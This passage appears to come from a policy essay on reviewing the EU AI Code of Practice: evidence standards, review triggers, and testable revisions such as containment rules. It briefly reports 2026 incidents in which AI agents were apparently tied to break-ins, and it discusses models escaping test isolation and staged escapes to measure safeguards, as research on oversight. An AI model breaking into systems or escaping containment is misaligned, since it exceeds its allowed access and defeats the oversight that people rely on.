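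The opposite worry is that a fixed text will fall behind. ALLAI describes the Code as a living instrument that should evolve with the technology and with major incidents. A company could point out that many measures already require "state-of-the-art" methods, which Zacherl's copy of the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Signatories therefore have to improve their model evaluations as the science advances, even if the text stays the same. But this requirement only raises the standard for duties already in the Code, so it couldn't have filled the gap on containment.

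The most serious objection is that companies control most of the evidence. They decide which logs to keep, which incidents to investigate and often what to publish. A company might promote evidence for a rule it already follows but its competitors don't.

The AI Office can check by demanding documents and, according to Mondaq, by evaluating a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Under Measure 7.3, a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. These powers are much less useful when the company hasn't noticed a failure. Reviewers should therefore look for supporting evidence from outside the company, such as a victim's logs or an independent test, before proposing an expensive new duty.

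### When to remove or relax a measure

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a measure is unnecessary, because the measure may be what prevented them. Reviewers should look for better reasons to remove it, such as proof that another measure catches the same problems, that a more efficient method works equally well, or that the risk is smaller than the drafters believed. A recital in the Code already supports the second reason, stating that more efficient methods with equal or better safety outcomes deserve consideration for wider adoption.

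External evaluation is a good test case because the industry paper proposed making it optional. Suppose outside evaluators examined 30 models and found no serious problem that the companies' own tests had missed. The true rate of such problems could still be as high as 10%, which might be acceptable for a minor risk but not for biological weapons. It would take at least 300 evaluations to lower that upper limit to 1%, and the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters expected might take many years to produce that many.

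Reviewers could learn more quickly by planting faults in models and having both company staff and outside evaluators look for them. If the staff found as many faults as the outsiders did, including the most dangerous ones, the case for relaxing the requirement would be much stronger. Outsiders would still be independent, which is valuable even when they are no more technically skilled.

The Code contains a useful precedent for restoring relaxed requirements. A signatory can do less work on a model if it is as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". If the earlier model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full requirements. Other relaxed measures could be restored in the same way after a specified result, such as a laboratory trial showing that current models gave novices substantial help.

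### Fixed reviews and preset triggers

A fixed review schedule gives companies time to prepare and lets reviewers compare many findings at once. Its main weakness is delay. If a review ended in July 2027 and a new kind of failure appeared that September, the next scheduled review could be almost two years away.

A preset trigger could start a review of the Code when a specified event happened, such as a second similar serious incident at a different provider within 12 months. Measures 1.3 and 7.6 already work this way for each company's own documents, but nothing similar exists for the Code itself.

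In 2026, this trigger could have started a review almost a year before the July 2027 deadline. OpenAI publicly connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days later. However, a rule drafted in August would have relied on Anthropic's first explanation, which the company withdrew in September. A trigger should therefore start an investigation, and the Code should stay unchanged until reviewers have examined the causes.

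The trigger also has to be unlikely to occur by coincidence. Suppose ten providers each have a 20% chance per year of a certain minor incident, independently of one another. At least two of them would have one in about 62% of years, so the trigger would lead to a review in most years. If the chance were 2%, the trigger would occur by coincidence in fewer than 2% of years.

"Similar" should refer to how the failure happened, and the AI Office should check that the two cases are separate. The OECD's duplicate entries show how one break-in could look like two. Two providers' failures might also have a single cause if both used the same contractor.

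The AI Office would have to do the counting itself, because companies don't see one another's confidential reports. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement between companies is too narrow for this. It covers only risks to national security and public safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), so harm to chatbot users' mental health would probably fall outside it.

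A combination would work best, with a full review every two years and a few triggers for narrower reviews in between:

| Trigger | What the AI Office would review |
|---|---|
| Similar serious incidents at two providers within 12 months | The measure that should have prevented them |
| One death or major infrastructure failure despite full compliance | The safeguard that failed |
| Several signatories reach a risk tier much earlier than they forecast | The rules on safety margins |
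| A large trial of current models rules out more than a small danger | Whether to relax the related measure |

The AI Office could commit to publishing its decision within four months, including its reasons if it changed nothing. In most cases it might respond with guidance or enforcement. Any new text would still need companies' signatures, so a trigger would bring the decision forward without forcing them to accept the result.

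### Writing a revision that reviewers can test

Before a new rule takes effect, reviewers should decide how to measure whether it works. A containment rule could read: "Signatories will isolate every test of a model's ability to attack computer systems, monitor all outgoing connections, and record the number of runs and escapes." The rule requires these records because without them nobody could judge whether the isolation works.

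Signatories would next establish a baseline by counting runs and escapes for several months under the old rules, using the same definitions they would use afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues warn that repeated changes to incident categories make it hard to compare periods. If reviewers had to change a definition later, companies could apply both versions for a while.

Real escapes may be too rare to show an effect, so an independent evaluator could also stage some. If the old safeguards stopped 60 of 100 staged escapes and the new ones stopped 85 of another 100 of equal difficulty, the improvement would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 37. Reviewers could reach that conclusion within weeks, but it would apply only to the escape methods the evaluator had thought of.

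Reviewers could learn more from introducing new safeguards in stages within each company than from comparing companies, which would be less reliable because only a few have models with systemic risk and they differ in many ways. For example, a company could choose half of its test environments at random to receive the new safeguards first, then stage the same attacks in both halves. It should do this only where the old safeguards are good enough for testing to continue safely.

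Reviewers should also track reports of problems that the rule isn't supposed to affect. If recorded escapes fell by half after the containment rule took effect, but reports of unrelated security problems fell by half too, companies might just be reporting less. Reviewers should track the rule's burdens as well, including staff time and legitimate tests that the safeguards blocked.

Finally, the revision should set a date for publishing the results and specify what would happen next. If signatories had followed the containment rule for two years and staged escapes still succeeded as often as before, reviewers should treat the rule as a failed safeguard and replace it. If signatories had never put the rule into practice, the AI Office should enforce it before anyone concludes that it doesn't work.
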